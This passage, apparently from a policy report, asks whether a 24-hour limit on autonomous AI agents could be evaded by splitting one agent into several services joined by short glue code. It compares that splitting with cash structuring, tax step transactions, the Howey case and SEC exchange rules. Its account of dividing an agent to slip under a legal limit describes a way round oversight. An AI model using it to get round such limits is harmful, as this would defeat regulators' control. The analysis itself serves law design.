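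where *I* measures how much one quantity tells us about another. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the record that the agent wrote it from. An ideal single agent with the full record will therefore do at least as well as a team that passes summaries.

The theorem's two sides are equal if the message keeps everything relevant, as it does when the glue code forwards the full record to the planner. The theorem also assumes that the single agent uses its record perfectly, which real models may not do when the record is long.

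The strongest case for dividing work comes from an experiment in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), where human experts divided up a task with a great deal of context and raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Six automated ways of organising a team did much worse. In almost every test, they lost to a simple method that samples several answers from one model and keeps the most common one, and that method often cost less than a tenth as much.

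Coordination also takes up part of the budget. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent needed 7.2 turns on average and a team with an orchestrator needed 27.7. Both had the same total budget, so messages between agents left less of it for thinking about the task. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and a curve fitted to the data predicts about 157 turns for ten agents.

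Kim and colleagues report that independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often the team fails. The independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, the orchestrated team on 53.7%, and the single agent on 53.4%.

### How errors add up over a long run

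A system that works for a week takes many steps, so even a low error rate matters. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error spoils the run. The chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Adding a checker that catches nine errors in ten and allows one retry cuts the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.109%. Out of 1,000 steps, 10 go wrong at first. The checker misses 1 and sends back 9, and an average of about 0.09 steps fail again on the retry. The chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.99891¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

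| Steps in a row | No checker | Checker and one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 200 (the shop's week) | 13% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 34% |

A checking service could therefore turn a system that usually breaks down within a week into one that usually doesn't. But catching nine in ten errors is an optimistic assumption. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams whose members checked one another reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. If a checker removed only that share of errors at each step, 100 steps would all succeed about 46% of the time.

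A checker built on the same model as the planner may also share the planner's blind spots, which would break the assumption that errors are independent. The shop's checking service looks at results after the action, so it can correct a wrong price but cannot recall an email sent to the wrong customer. On the other hand, the calculation is too pessimistic for work like running a shop, where many errors do no lasting harm and a system that notices a bad week of sales can change its plan.

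A single agent can use a checker too, so checking is not an advantage of splitting itself. *PACE* recommends giving any checker to both sides of a comparison for this reason. Still, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites a system that completed a million-step task with zero errors by giving each step to a separate call. To have even a 50% chance of doing this, a system must average fewer than one uncorrected error per 1.4 million steps or so.

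### Shared standards for connecting services

Builders once had to write a separate connector for every pair of program and service, so ten programs using the same twenty services would need up to 200 connectors. With a shared standard, each program and each service has to support it only once, which takes 30 implementations.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is one such standard for tools. A service publishes a list of its tools in a fixed format, describing each tool and the input it needs. The glue code passes this list to the model, which can then choose a tool the programmer had never heard of. Agent2Agent is a similar standard for communication between agents. Each agent publishes a description of its skills, and other agents can send it tasks and receive the results.

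Barbaste and colleagues found that eight of their eleven harnesses support MCP. Some products now connect whole agents in a similar way. One harness, OpenHands, can run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI interchangeably, and Omnigent, a program from Databricks, controls eleven companies' harnesses through a single interface. The customer still has to arrange accounts, payments and permissions with each service, but standards make it easy to replace one. If one firm stopped serving the shop, the owner might only have to change a line in a settings file.

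They also make services harder to tell apart from outside. Barbaste and colleagues found that a program can now call a whole agent through the same kind of interface it uses to call a model. So a request that looks like one question to one bounded service may start a long chain of actions.

### Could a ban on the glue code work?

The glue code is short mainly because the models are strong. With GPT-4o, an older model, reported scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. The top score came from Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed procedure of finding the fault, repairing it and testing the repair. Newer models can work out such a procedure on their own. Weak models still need more help. Liu and Han cite a study in which better management of the record nearly doubled a small model's score when it could read only a limited amount of text.

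A law that kept the strongest planning models from the public would therefore make the planning worse and the glue code harder to write. A law that left those models available and banned only the glue code would have little effect, because the code is about 100 lines of ordinary programming that a customer could write or copy in an afternoon. Its central part, a loop that calls a service and stores the answer, also appears in programs that back up files or check the weather, so a definition wide enough to catch every version would cover a large amount of harmless software.

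Regulators could more easily restrict the large commercial harnesses, because their makers are known, but doing so might leave customers running less safe agents. Barbaste and colleagues found that large harnesses differ from small ones mainly in safety, recovery from failures, cost control and room for extensions, and much less in how many tasks they complete. Customers who lost access to a large harness could therefore switch to a short program with similar abilities and fewer permission checks.

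The performance penalty won't prevent evasion either, as long as the planner can read the whole record. Lawmakers could create a penalty by limiting how much of the record a planning service may accept, but that would also affect people who use the same services to read long contracts or medical histories. They could avoid having to define the joining code by banning people from running an unattended loop past a time limit, but officials would then have to look at which services the loop calls and what they accomplish together.

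## How does financial law stop people from splitting transactions?

American officials have had to judge separate cash transactions together for decades. Since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks have had to report cash deposits, withdrawals and exchanges of more than $10,000. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and investigators use them to look for money laundering and tax evasion. A large cash deposit is legal, and the customer has to do little beyond showing identification. But someone who wants to hide $27,000 from the government can deposit it as three sums of $9,000, none of which reaches the threshold. Lawyers call this *structuring*, which means dividing a transaction to avoid a legal reporting duty.

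US law has two tools against splitting cash transactions. An *aggregation rule* makes banks add up a customer's cash before comparing the total with the reporting threshold, whatever the customer's motive. A *purpose offence* makes it a crime to divide the cash in order to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. Before 1986, several federal appeals courts did not treat structuring as a crime, which caused problems for prosecutors pursuing drug money, according to *Structuring*, a page from an archived Justice Department manual for prosecutors.

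### Adding up one day's cash

Under the US aggregation rule (31 CFR 1010.313), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. All of a bank's US branches count as one bank, so using different branches doesn't avoid the rule. Having other people make the deposits doesn't avoid it either, if the bank knows whose money it is.

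The rule also counts deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday as received on the next business day, which prevents people from splitting a sum across those days. Someone who puts $9,000 into the night safe on each of Friday, Saturday and Sunday is treated as having deposited $27,000 on Monday.

The rule is only as effective as the bank's knowledge of its customers. For any transaction it has to report, the bank must check and record the name and address of the person at the counter, and the account and taxpayer numbers of whoever the money belongs to. Writing "known customer" on the form does not meet the requirement.

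Adding up transactions is harder when one person owns several companies. FinCEN ruled on an owner of three incorporated businesses, with separate tax numbers and accounts, who regularly used one business's money to pay the others' expenses. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation* gave further guidance after banks asked about less obvious cases. Banks may normally presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, but should add their cash transactions together if the businesses are not really run separately, for example if they share staff and premises and pay each other's bills. So even this arithmetical rule sometimes requires a judgement about whether formally separate businesses are really one. Courts and regulators make that judgement much more often when a whole business has been divided.

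The aggregation rule has two gaps. It applies to each bank separately, since no bank has to find out what a customer deposited elsewhere, and the total resets to zero every business day.

### The crime of structuring

Congress covered both gaps in 1986 with section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It forbids anyone to structure a transaction with one or more financial institutions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. Attempting to do so, or helping someone else do it, is also a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person does it while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

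The definition is deliberately broad. According to the examiners' manual of the FFIEC, a council of federal bank regulators, it covers cash transactions in any amount, at any number of institutions, on any number of days and in any manner, if the purpose is to evade the report. Under the regulation, as reproduced on the website QuickCEN, the cash need not exceed $10,000 at any single bank on any single day. Whether the transactions are an offence therefore depends almost entirely on their purpose.

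Suppose three people each split $27,000 in cash into three $9,000 deposits. The first makes all three at one bank on a Tuesday, hoping to avoid a report. The second makes them at three different banks that day, for the same reason. The third is a grocer whose insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash on the way to the bank, so the grocer deposits $9,000 a day on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday.

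| Deposits | Does the bank have to add them up? | Has the depositor committed a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, one day, to avoid the report | Yes, if it knows they are for one person, and it reports $27,000 | Yes, although the attempt failed |
| Three banks, one day, to avoid the report | No, each bank has only $9,000 | Yes, if prosecutors can prove the purpose |
| One bank, three days, because of insurance | No, each day's total is $9,000 | No |

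If the grocer made all three trips on Tuesday, the bank would file a report and nothing else need happen. The aggregation rule can ignore motive because an innocent person faces nothing worse under it than a report. The purpose offence can send someone to prison, so it has to distinguish the grocer from someone with identical bank statements who split the transactions to avoid a report.

### How much a person has to know

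In 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from playing blackjack. When he came back with $100,000 in cash, a casino official explained that the casino had to report any cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. A casino employee went with him to local banks. After learning that banks had to file reports too, he bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each of several banks.

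Ratzlaf plainly meant to avoid the reports, but the penalty provision at the time applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (January 1994), the Supreme Court held five to four that the government therefore had to prove he knew that avoiding them was illegal. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that people have ordinary reasons to keep cash deposits small, such as fear of burglary or a wish to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

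According to the Justice Department, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after the decision because agents had generally not collected evidence about whether suspects knew that structuring was a crime. Courts also applied the decision to old convictions, and people began petitioning to overturn theirs.

In September 1994, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal. They must still prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to avoid the report. The offence therefore continues to depend on evidence of what the depositor knew and intended.

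In November 1988, weeks after Ratzlaf went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques, Congress made this method harder by barring banks from selling such cheques for $3,000 or more in cash without verifying the buyer's identity. The U.S. Code applies that limit to a "group of such contemporaneous transactions" as well as to a single one, so cheques bought at about the same time count together toward the $3,000.

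Drafters of AI law will face the same choice about whether to require knowledge that splitting is illegal. If a court read a wilfulness condition into a clause against circumvention, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, the managers who rebuilt the shop's agent as five services could argue that they knew about the 24-hour limit but thought dividing the agent was a lawful way to comply. Bank customers have not been able to use the equivalent argument since 1994.

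### What happened to people with lawful money

The government can also take the property through *civil forfeiture*, without charging the owner with a crime. Law enforcement agents need probable cause to seize a bank account. If the owner contests the case, the government has to show only that structuring more likely than not occurred.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reviewed how the IRS had used this power against structuring. For its 2017 report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, TIGTA drew a random sample of 306 investigations from a population of 431 covering fiscal years 2012 to 2014. It excluded five that did not fit and 23 in which it could not determine the source of the money. Of the remaining 278, 252 (91%) involved lawful money, and the other 26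 involved an illegal source or other illegal activity. The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government seized and kept $17.1 million.

Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* names some of them, including Carole Hinders, an Iowa restaurant owner who lost $33,000, and Lyndon McLellan, a North Carolina convenience store owner who lost $107,000.

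Investigators worked mainly from patterns in bank records. TIGTA examined seizure documents for 235 of the investigations and found that 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. In 29%, the same person had also made transactions above $10,000, which a determined evader would have avoided. In 37%, the bank had already added up some same-day transactions and filed the report that the customer was supposedly evading.

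The evidence for the seizure included an interview with the owner in only six of the 235 cases. Of the interviews for which TIGTA obtained a record, 92% took place after the seizure. A judge deciding on a warrant therefore had the dates and amounts but not the owner's explanation. In 54 of 229 interviews, owners gave reasonable explanations that agents could have checked, such as insurance limits or cash withdrawn to buy stock. In 43 of those 54 cases, TIGTA found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation.

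The 91% figure needs some care, though, because people can also structure lawful money. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000 on purpose. TIGTA accepted some other explanations as reasonable, such as wanting to avoid the "hassle" of the form, but these are not obviously legal defences, because the offence forbids avoiding the form. TIGTA also thought that many of the patterns might indicate tax avoidance, though nobody had established it. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that Richard Weber, then head of criminal investigation at the IRS, replied that the agency had never violated the structuring laws, which do not distinguish lawful money from unlawful money.

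Weber was right about the statute, but the IRS's own manual described the purpose of its seizures as disrupting criminal enterprises, and most of the people in the sample weren't running one. They also had little practical chance to argue that in court. Only one of the 252 owners of lawful money got a judge's ruling, and that owner won because the government had missed a filing deadline. Police forces and other agencies that took part in these cases received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, which gave them a reason to prefer quick seizures to slow investigations.

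In October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money from legal sources in structuring cases, except in exceptional circumstances. The announcement coincided with a *New York Times* article about the seizures. The number of cases was already falling, but it fell much faster afterwards.

| Fiscal year | Investigations with civil seizures for structuring | Value seized |
|---|---|---|
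| 2012 | 241 | $41.0 million |
| 2013 | 227 | $51.6 million |
| 2014 | 171 | $31.8 million |
| 2015 (after the change) | 22 | $6.2 million |

Congress wrote the policy into law in July 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime, according to the U.S. Code's *Search and forfeiture of monetary instruments*. It must try to notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner asks for a hearing, the IRS must return the property unless a court finds probable cause, normally within another 30 days. The Institute for Justice (2019), a law firm that represented several of the owners, says people had previously waited months or even years to see a judge.

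These limits apply only to civil seizures by the IRS. Structuring lawful money is still a crime, and a court that convicts someone of it must order them to forfeit the money involved.

### Thresholds and reports in 2025 and 2026

The threshold has been $10,000 since the 1970s, when that sum bought roughly what $80,000 buys now, so inflation has brought more ordinary customers under the rule. The American Bankers Association says banks file 20 million cash reports. John Court of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest banks, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that law enforcement never opens most of them. In *Testimony of John Court* (2026), he also asked Congress and FinCEN to abolish the aggregation requirement, or at least raise the threshold.

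Several proposals would raise the reporting threshold. The STREAMLINE Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would set it at $30,000, according to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* passed committee in March 2026, and the House Financial Services Committee (2026) then urged FinCEN to prioritize an increase. In July, FinCEN's director said Treasury officials might raise the threshold, though their current proposal would not, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering higher thresholds that would also depend on how long a bank had known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). As of early December, the threshold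 still appears to be $10,000.

If the reporting threshold were $30,000, each of the three people could deposit the full $27,000 at once without a report. If aggregation were abolished, someone could make three $9,000 deposits at the same counter on the same afternoon, and the bank would not have to report them as a single transaction. The government would have to notice the pattern some other way and then prove the motive.

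Banks have a separate duty to report suspicious activity, and this is how most suspected structuring comes to the government's attention. FinCEN counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, of which 1.25 million were about structuring, according to Sphinx's *What is Structuring in Banking*, a software vendor's guide. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they need not file a report merely because transactions come close to $10,000. A structuring report is required only if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade reporting, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* explains. A Treasury under secretary had called the effort spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary, according to Morrison Foerster's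 *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. The change partly corrects the mistake that TIGTA found, of treating a pattern of transactions as proof of intent.

Few of these reports lead to a conviction for structuring. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a data project at Syracuse University, showed four convictions under section 5324 partway through fiscal 2026. The project usually classifies cases by their lead charge, so this probably leaves out people whose main conviction was for another crime, such as drug dealing. Even so, four is very few compared with more than a million reports a year. Prosecutors seem to rarely use the offence on its own, and its main value may be to deter people and give investigators a starting point.

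Some changes have tightened the rules. Where officials suspect evasion, the Treasury can order businesses in a particular area to report much smaller sums. In September 2026, FinCEN required some money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). Someone there with $27,000 would need 28 transactions to stay below the threshold instead of three. A lower threshold does not stop splitting, but it makes splitting tedious and much easier to notice. It also produces a great many reports on people sending wages home.

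### Linked transactions and blocked owners

EU anti-money-laundering law requires banks to add linked transactions together, with no one-day limit. Under the 2015 directive, a bank has to identify an occasional customer who makes a transaction of €15,000 or more, whether in one operation or in several that appear to be linked. A regulation that applies from July 2027 lowers the threshold to €10,000 and defines linked transactions by their similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a period of time. Nobody has to prove that the customer meant to evade anything. Three deposits of €9,000 on three successive days could count as one transaction, whereas the American aggregation rule would not combine them. However, the bank has to judge which transactions look linked, and two careful banks could reach different answers.

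US sanctions law goes further and adds up the holdings of different people. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control freezes the property of people on its sanctions lists, whom it calls blocked persons. Since 2014, it has also treated a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it. If one owns 30% and another owns 25%, the company is blocked, even if the two are on different lists and there is no evidence that they planned it together.

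This rule counts ownership and ignores control, so a blocked person who cuts their stake to 49% but still runs the company can keep it off the list, at least until officials add it by name. The purpose offence was written to avoid this weakness.

### What would carry over to AI

The shop managers who rebuilt their agent are like the customer who visits three banks. An offence based on purpose would cover them and any consultant who knowingly helped. It would not cover people who combine services innocently, or markets where services combine without anyone directing them, so lawmakers would also need a rule that counts the services together regardless of motive.

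The comparison with cash becomes difficult when firms have to add up a customer's activity. If each AI firm had to total the running time of a customer's calls and stop at 24 hours, the limit would have the same gap as the aggregation rule. Three banks can each accept $10,000 in cash from one person in a day without filing a report, and five AI firms could each run the shop's program for 24 hours, keeping it going for 120 hours in total.

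Relying on the total would also catch the wrong people. An office of 200 employees who each ask a translation service for one ten-minute job uses 33 hours and 20 minutes in a day, as much as the shop took from each service in its week, though nothing in the office is autonomous. Without a one-day window like the banks', even one person making one such request a day would pass 24 hours in 144 days.

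Split cash is easy to add back up because it is measured in one unit and dividing it doesn't change it. The $27,000 existed before the customer split it, and $9,000 at one bank plus $9,000 at another is $18,000. A planning call and a memory call can't be added this way, because autonomy depends on how the glue code connects them. Hours, actions and computation are easy to count, but researchers have not agreed that any of them measures autonomy. The EU's approach of looking for a common origin, destination and purpose may therefore be a better model than the American one, though purpose is much harder to recognise in a stream of questions than in a series of payments.

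Inflation has made the fixed $10,000 threshold stricter over fifty years. A fixed limit in hours would instead become looser, because faster AI systems get more done in the same 24 hours.

Banks must also identify their customers, so the same name and tax number can connect accounts at different banks. An AI firm, by contrast, may know little more than a customer's email address and payment card. Whether AI firms could detect a split system at all is a separate question.

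TIGTA's findings suggest how enforcement of an AI law could go wrong. Many customers who kept deposits under $10,000 had lawful businesses, and some kept them small for reasons unrelated to reporting. Software developers keep calls short because short calls are cheaper and easier to restart after a failure. If officials treated a long series of nine-minute calls as evidence of evasion, they would mostly find ordinary programs. A sensible law would require officials to ask the owner for an explanation before shutting anything down. The IRS mostly failed to do this before it took people's money.

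The financial rules also enforce a reporting requirement, while a ban on autonomous agents would prohibit the activity itself. Anyone may deposit $27,000, so when the aggregation rule applies to an innocent person, the result is some paperwork. If a similar rule added up AI services and the total passed a legal limit, an innocent owner would be breaking the law. A lawmaker could reduce that risk by instead requiring a report from people who run unattended loops past 24 hours, which would at least show how common such loops are. A reporting requirement would not be enough for Cohen and colleagues, who think some agents would be too dangerous to run even once.

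## How does financial law treat one regulated business divided among several contracts or firms?

Adding up the parts works when cash is split into smaller sums, but not for the online shop, because its owner has divided a function among five services that each do a different job.

Financial law has dealt with divided functions since at least the 1930s. Promoters have sold an investment as a plot of land plus a separate farming contract, and taxpayers have turned a dividend into a series of company transactions. One man built a securities exchange out of a website, a server and a program on a public network. These cases are a closer comparison for split AI systems than split cash deposits are, because each involves a divided function.

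Courts often apply *substance over form*, the principle that they judge an arrangement by its real effect and not by its labels or separate documents. The principle doesn't settle which parts belong together, so a court also needs something that links them, such as a common seller or a shared plan. Depending on which link the court uses, the shop's five services count as one system or as separate systems.

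### An orange grove and a service contract

In the early 1940s, the W. J. Howey Company sold strips of its Florida citrus groves to the public. A sister company, Howey-in-the-Hills Service, offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit. The two companies were under *common control*, meaning that the same person or group directed both, although they were formally separate. Neither registered anything with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Selling land or tending trees does not normally count as selling a security.

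The SEC sued the W. J. Howey Co. A district court and a court of appeals saw an ordinary land sale and an ordinary management agreement, but the Supreme Court reversed them in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), usually known as *Howey*. The law's list of securities includes an "investment contract", which Congress had not defined. The Court defined it as an arrangement in which a person invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits solely from the efforts of the promoter or someone else.

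The Court looked at what the buyers were really getting. Most lived outside Florida and lacked the skill and equipment to grow citrus. Of 42 people who bought between February 1941 and May 1943, 31 bought less than five acres. Their plots averaged 1.33 acres, or about 64 trees, and had no fences. The service contract usually ran for ten years with no right to cancel. It gave the service company full possession of the land, and the owner could not enter to sell the fruit without the company's consent. The company pooled everyone's crop and paid each owner a share of the profits. A plot that small would hardly be worth farming on its own, but with the service contract it amounted to a share in a large citrus business.

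Buyers were free to hire someone else, and nine of the 51 did not sign the service contract. The companies were still liable because the law prohibits offering an unregistered security as well as selling one, and they had offered the whole package. An honest mistake about the law would not have excused them.

In *Howey*, the offer linked the land and the service. Two companies under common control offered both to the same customers and told them that investing in a grove was not feasible without a service arrangement. The Supreme Court had reached a similar result in 1943, when it held that some sales of oil leases were sales of securities because of how the promoters offered them. It reached a similar result again in 2004 in *SEC v. Edwards*, which concerned payphones that a company sold with an agreement to lease them back and run them for the buyer.

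The lower courts in *Howey* had much the same facts as the Supreme Court, since the two sides had agreed on most of them, but reached the opposite answer. Justice Frankfurter, who dissented, thought the case depended on whether the contracts were separate agreements or parts of a single transaction, and would have left that question to the trial judge. The first promoter to try a new kind of package therefore can't be sure how courts will treat it, though one who copied the citrus scheme after 1946 could be.

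A *Howey*-style test would probably not treat the shop's five services as one, because five unrelated firms each sold one service and none offered the owner a week of unattended selling. The test would treat them as one if a company advertised an autopilot for online shops, made up of the five subscriptions and the connecting program, and promised rising sales with no further effort from the owner. The offer alone would be enough, even if some customers took only the checking service. The test would therefore suit a law aimed at people who sell ready-made split systems, but it would miss customers who connect the services themselves, which takes about a hundred lines of code.

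### The steps of a tax plan

Tax law doesn't need a common seller, because one taxpayer usually arranges all the steps. In 1928, Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in another company. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved the new company six days after creating it. She received the shares, sold them, and claimed the lower capital gains rate. Every step followed the wording of the rules on corporate reorganisations.

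In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Evelyn Gregory owed tax as if she had received a dividend when she used a new company to transfer shares to herself. The Court ruled against her because the company had no business purpose and had never done anything except pass the shares along. Her motive did not decide the case, since the justices accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any lawful means.

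Courts developed the *step transaction doctrine* from decisions like this one. It lets them treat several formally separate steps as one transaction. The Tax Court, quoted in The Tax Adviser, described a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. In that case, "courts are not bound by the twisted path taken by the taxpayer". Courts have used three tests to decide when to merge the steps, and the last column of the table applies each test to the shop's 200 rounds of calls.

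| Test | When a court merges the steps | The shop's week |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | At the first step, the taxpayer already had a legal obligation to take the later ones | 200 separate rounds, because the owner may stop at any time |
| End result | The taxpayer planned the steps from the start as parts of one transaction, to reach a particular result | One system, because the owner wanted continuous unattended selling from the start |
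| Mutual interdependence | The earlier steps would have been fruitless without the later ones | Probably 200 separate rounds, because each round achieves something alone |

The mutual interdependence test joins the calls within a round because the services depend on one another. A planning call, for example, has no effect on sales until an action call carries out the plan. But the test may not join one round to the next. A round of five calls takes at most 50 minutes, and if it sets a better price for a slow-selling lamp, that price is still better if the program never runs again. A court using this test could therefore find 200 separate systems that each ran for at most 50 minutes, well within the 24-hour limit.

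The U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* is a similar case. Landowners sold three parcels to a conservation charity at a reduced price and claimed tax deductions for the gift. The IRS argued that the three transfers were interdependent. The court disagreed because the charity did not have to buy all three parcels and could have exercised its option on each one separately, depending on how much money Congress provided.

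In a case over a 1980 tax return, Super Market Developers claimed a loss on what it called a sale of its subsidiary, Weston. According to Tax Notes, the deal brought in $2,353,258 less than the company had paid for the Weston stock, and it wanted to use the loss to reduce its taxes for earlier years. But most of Weston's assets came straight back to the company under the same plan. The courts ruled for the government, treating the steps as a single liquidation of the subsidiary, which gave no deductible loss.

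The end-result test handles the shop best. It depends only on what the owner planned to achieve, so it would join the services whether or not the owner had heard of the 24-hour limit. That makes it broader than the purpose offence for cash deposits. However, the Tax Court's image of a twisted path assumes that the stops at B and C are unnecessary. An owner who subscribed to five services because they were cheap and worked well has an ordinary business reason for each one, and *Gregory* suggests that such a reason matters a great deal. The managers who had a working agent rebuilt as five services have no such reason.

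Outcomes are harder to predict because they can depend on which test a court picks. California Tax Lawyer (2002) describes the binding commitment as historically the most important factor, and the Supreme Court once suggested that courts could not merge steps without one. Most courts have since found that requirement far too rigid and seldom use it. Yet it is the easiest of the three tests for a business to check beforehand, because the business can read its own contracts. The other two require courts to judge the parties' plans and the usefulness of the steps, often years later. A taxpayer who guesses wrong normally owes the tax that the direct route would have cost, sometimes with penalties, which makes the uncertainty easier to tolerate.

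### A stock exchange in several pieces

US law defines a securities exchange as "any organization, association, or group of persons" that provides a marketplace for buyers and sellers of securities. An SEC rule adds that the marketplace must bring together the orders of multiple buyers and sellers and use fixed methods through which those orders interact and the parties agree on terms. The SEC calls this a functional test. It is the closest financial law comes to an aggregate-function test, because officials first determine what the whole arrangement does and then identify who provides it.

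When the SEC wrote the rule in 1998, it considered an organisation that arranges for separate entities to provide different pieces of a trading system. If the pieces together meet the definition of an exchange, the organisation counts as having set one up. The SEC's *Supplemental Information and Reopening of Comment Period* (2023) repeats this reasoning.

EtherDelta, a platform for trading digital tokens, had three main parts. A website displayed the best 500 offers to buy and to sell, and an ordinary server stored the full list of orders. Trades ran through a *smart contract*, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which is a public record that many independent computers maintain. The contract checked that both parties had the money or tokens and then recorded the exchange. EtherDelta's founder, Zachary Coburn, told users that the platform was decentralised because no exchange owner held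 their funds.

The SEC found that the "combined use" of EtherDelta's website, order list and smart contract made it an exchange (*In the Matter of Zachary Coburn*, 2018). Users had placed more than 3.6 million orders in about 17 months, including some for tokens that were securities. Coburn agreed to pay $388,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2018) described the case as its first against such a platform for operating as an unregistered exchange.

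The case shows that software in three places can be one exchange, but responsibility was easy to assign because Coburn had written and launched the smart contract, held the only key that could alter its fees, and had sole control of the operation. The SEC's order did not charge the owners of the computers that ran his program. The case settled, so no court examined the SEC's reasoning, and the findings bind no one but Coburn.

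The New York Stock Exchange's corporate affiliates sold wireless links to customers at its data centre, and the SEC said it could regulate them as part of the exchange. FindKnowDo's *D.C. Circuit Denies ICE/NYSE Challenge to SEC Regulation of Wireless Services* reports that the companies challenged this before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which ruled against them unanimously in 2022. The judges held that a "group of persons" certainly includes closely connected corporate affiliates. They thought the key consideration was probably whether the companies were acting in concert, and that affiliation without control might or might not be enough. The ruling leaves open how the phrase applies to firms with no common owner.

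#### The 2022 proposal

In January 2022, the SEC proposed to widen its definition of an exchange to include platforms on which people only signal an interest in trading, without placing firm orders, and platforms that supply "communication protocols" for negotiating a trade. Crypto businesses asked who would have to register when a trading system consisted of programs written by different people and run on computers with different owners.

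The SEC's answer, in the 2023 release, is the most detailed official account of when separate people form one regulated business. Officials would consider whether people acted in concert, which could include an informal agreement, and whether they shared control. The release works through several kinds of participant:

- Two firms that agree to combine one's list of orders with the other's system for matching them could both belong to the group.
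- A person who can change how the system matches trades, who may use it or who shares the revenue has control over it.
- An ordinary vendor is outside the group unless it shares control with its customer. Suppliers of electricity or telephone lines are outside it.
- A programmer who publishes code independently, with no agreement about its use, is less likely to belong, even if a stranger later builds a marketplace with it. A programmer whom someone paid for the code might belong.
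- A company that launches a trading program which nobody can alter afterwards is still responsible for it.

Everyone in the group would share responsibility for obeying the law, though they could choose one member to register on behalf of all.

Industry lawyers objected to how far this could extend. The law firm Goodwin (2023) warned that "acting in concert" could draw in groups of unrelated parties, including programmers and the operators of computers that verify blockchain transactions. Jones Day's *SEC Seeks Additional Comment on Whether DeFi Systems Must Register as Exchanges* (2023) pointed out that the SEC had listed factors instead of defining the group. Some commenters doubted that anyone in such a system would have the information the forms required. Law professor James Tierney sided with the SEC, arguing that people who each supply an essential part of a market can be a group even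 when their roles are decentralised.

The SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others on June 12, 2025, according to Morris, Manning & Martin's *Formal Withdrawal of SEC Rule Proposals* (2025). The SEC's *Amendments Regarding the Definition of "Exchange" and Alternative Trading Systems* (2025) explains that the agency does not intend to issue a final version and would have to start again with a new proposal. The withdrawal stopped the expansion but left the 1998 rule and the statute's words "group of persons" in place.

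Since then, the SEC has moved towards exemptions. In September 2026, it exempted some software-based venues for digital versions of listed stocks from the definition of an exchange for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026). The venues must limit trading volume and publish transaction data, among other conditions. The exemption suggests that the definition did not clearly exclude such venues.

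#### The shop as a group of persons

If the 24-hour law used the same structure, it would cover any organisation or group of persons that provides unattended pursuit of a goal for more than a day. The shop's week would easily meet the functional part of that definition. Under the 1998 principle, the owner would be responsible for the whole because they arranged for separate firms to supply the pieces, even though each firm stopped after ten minutes.

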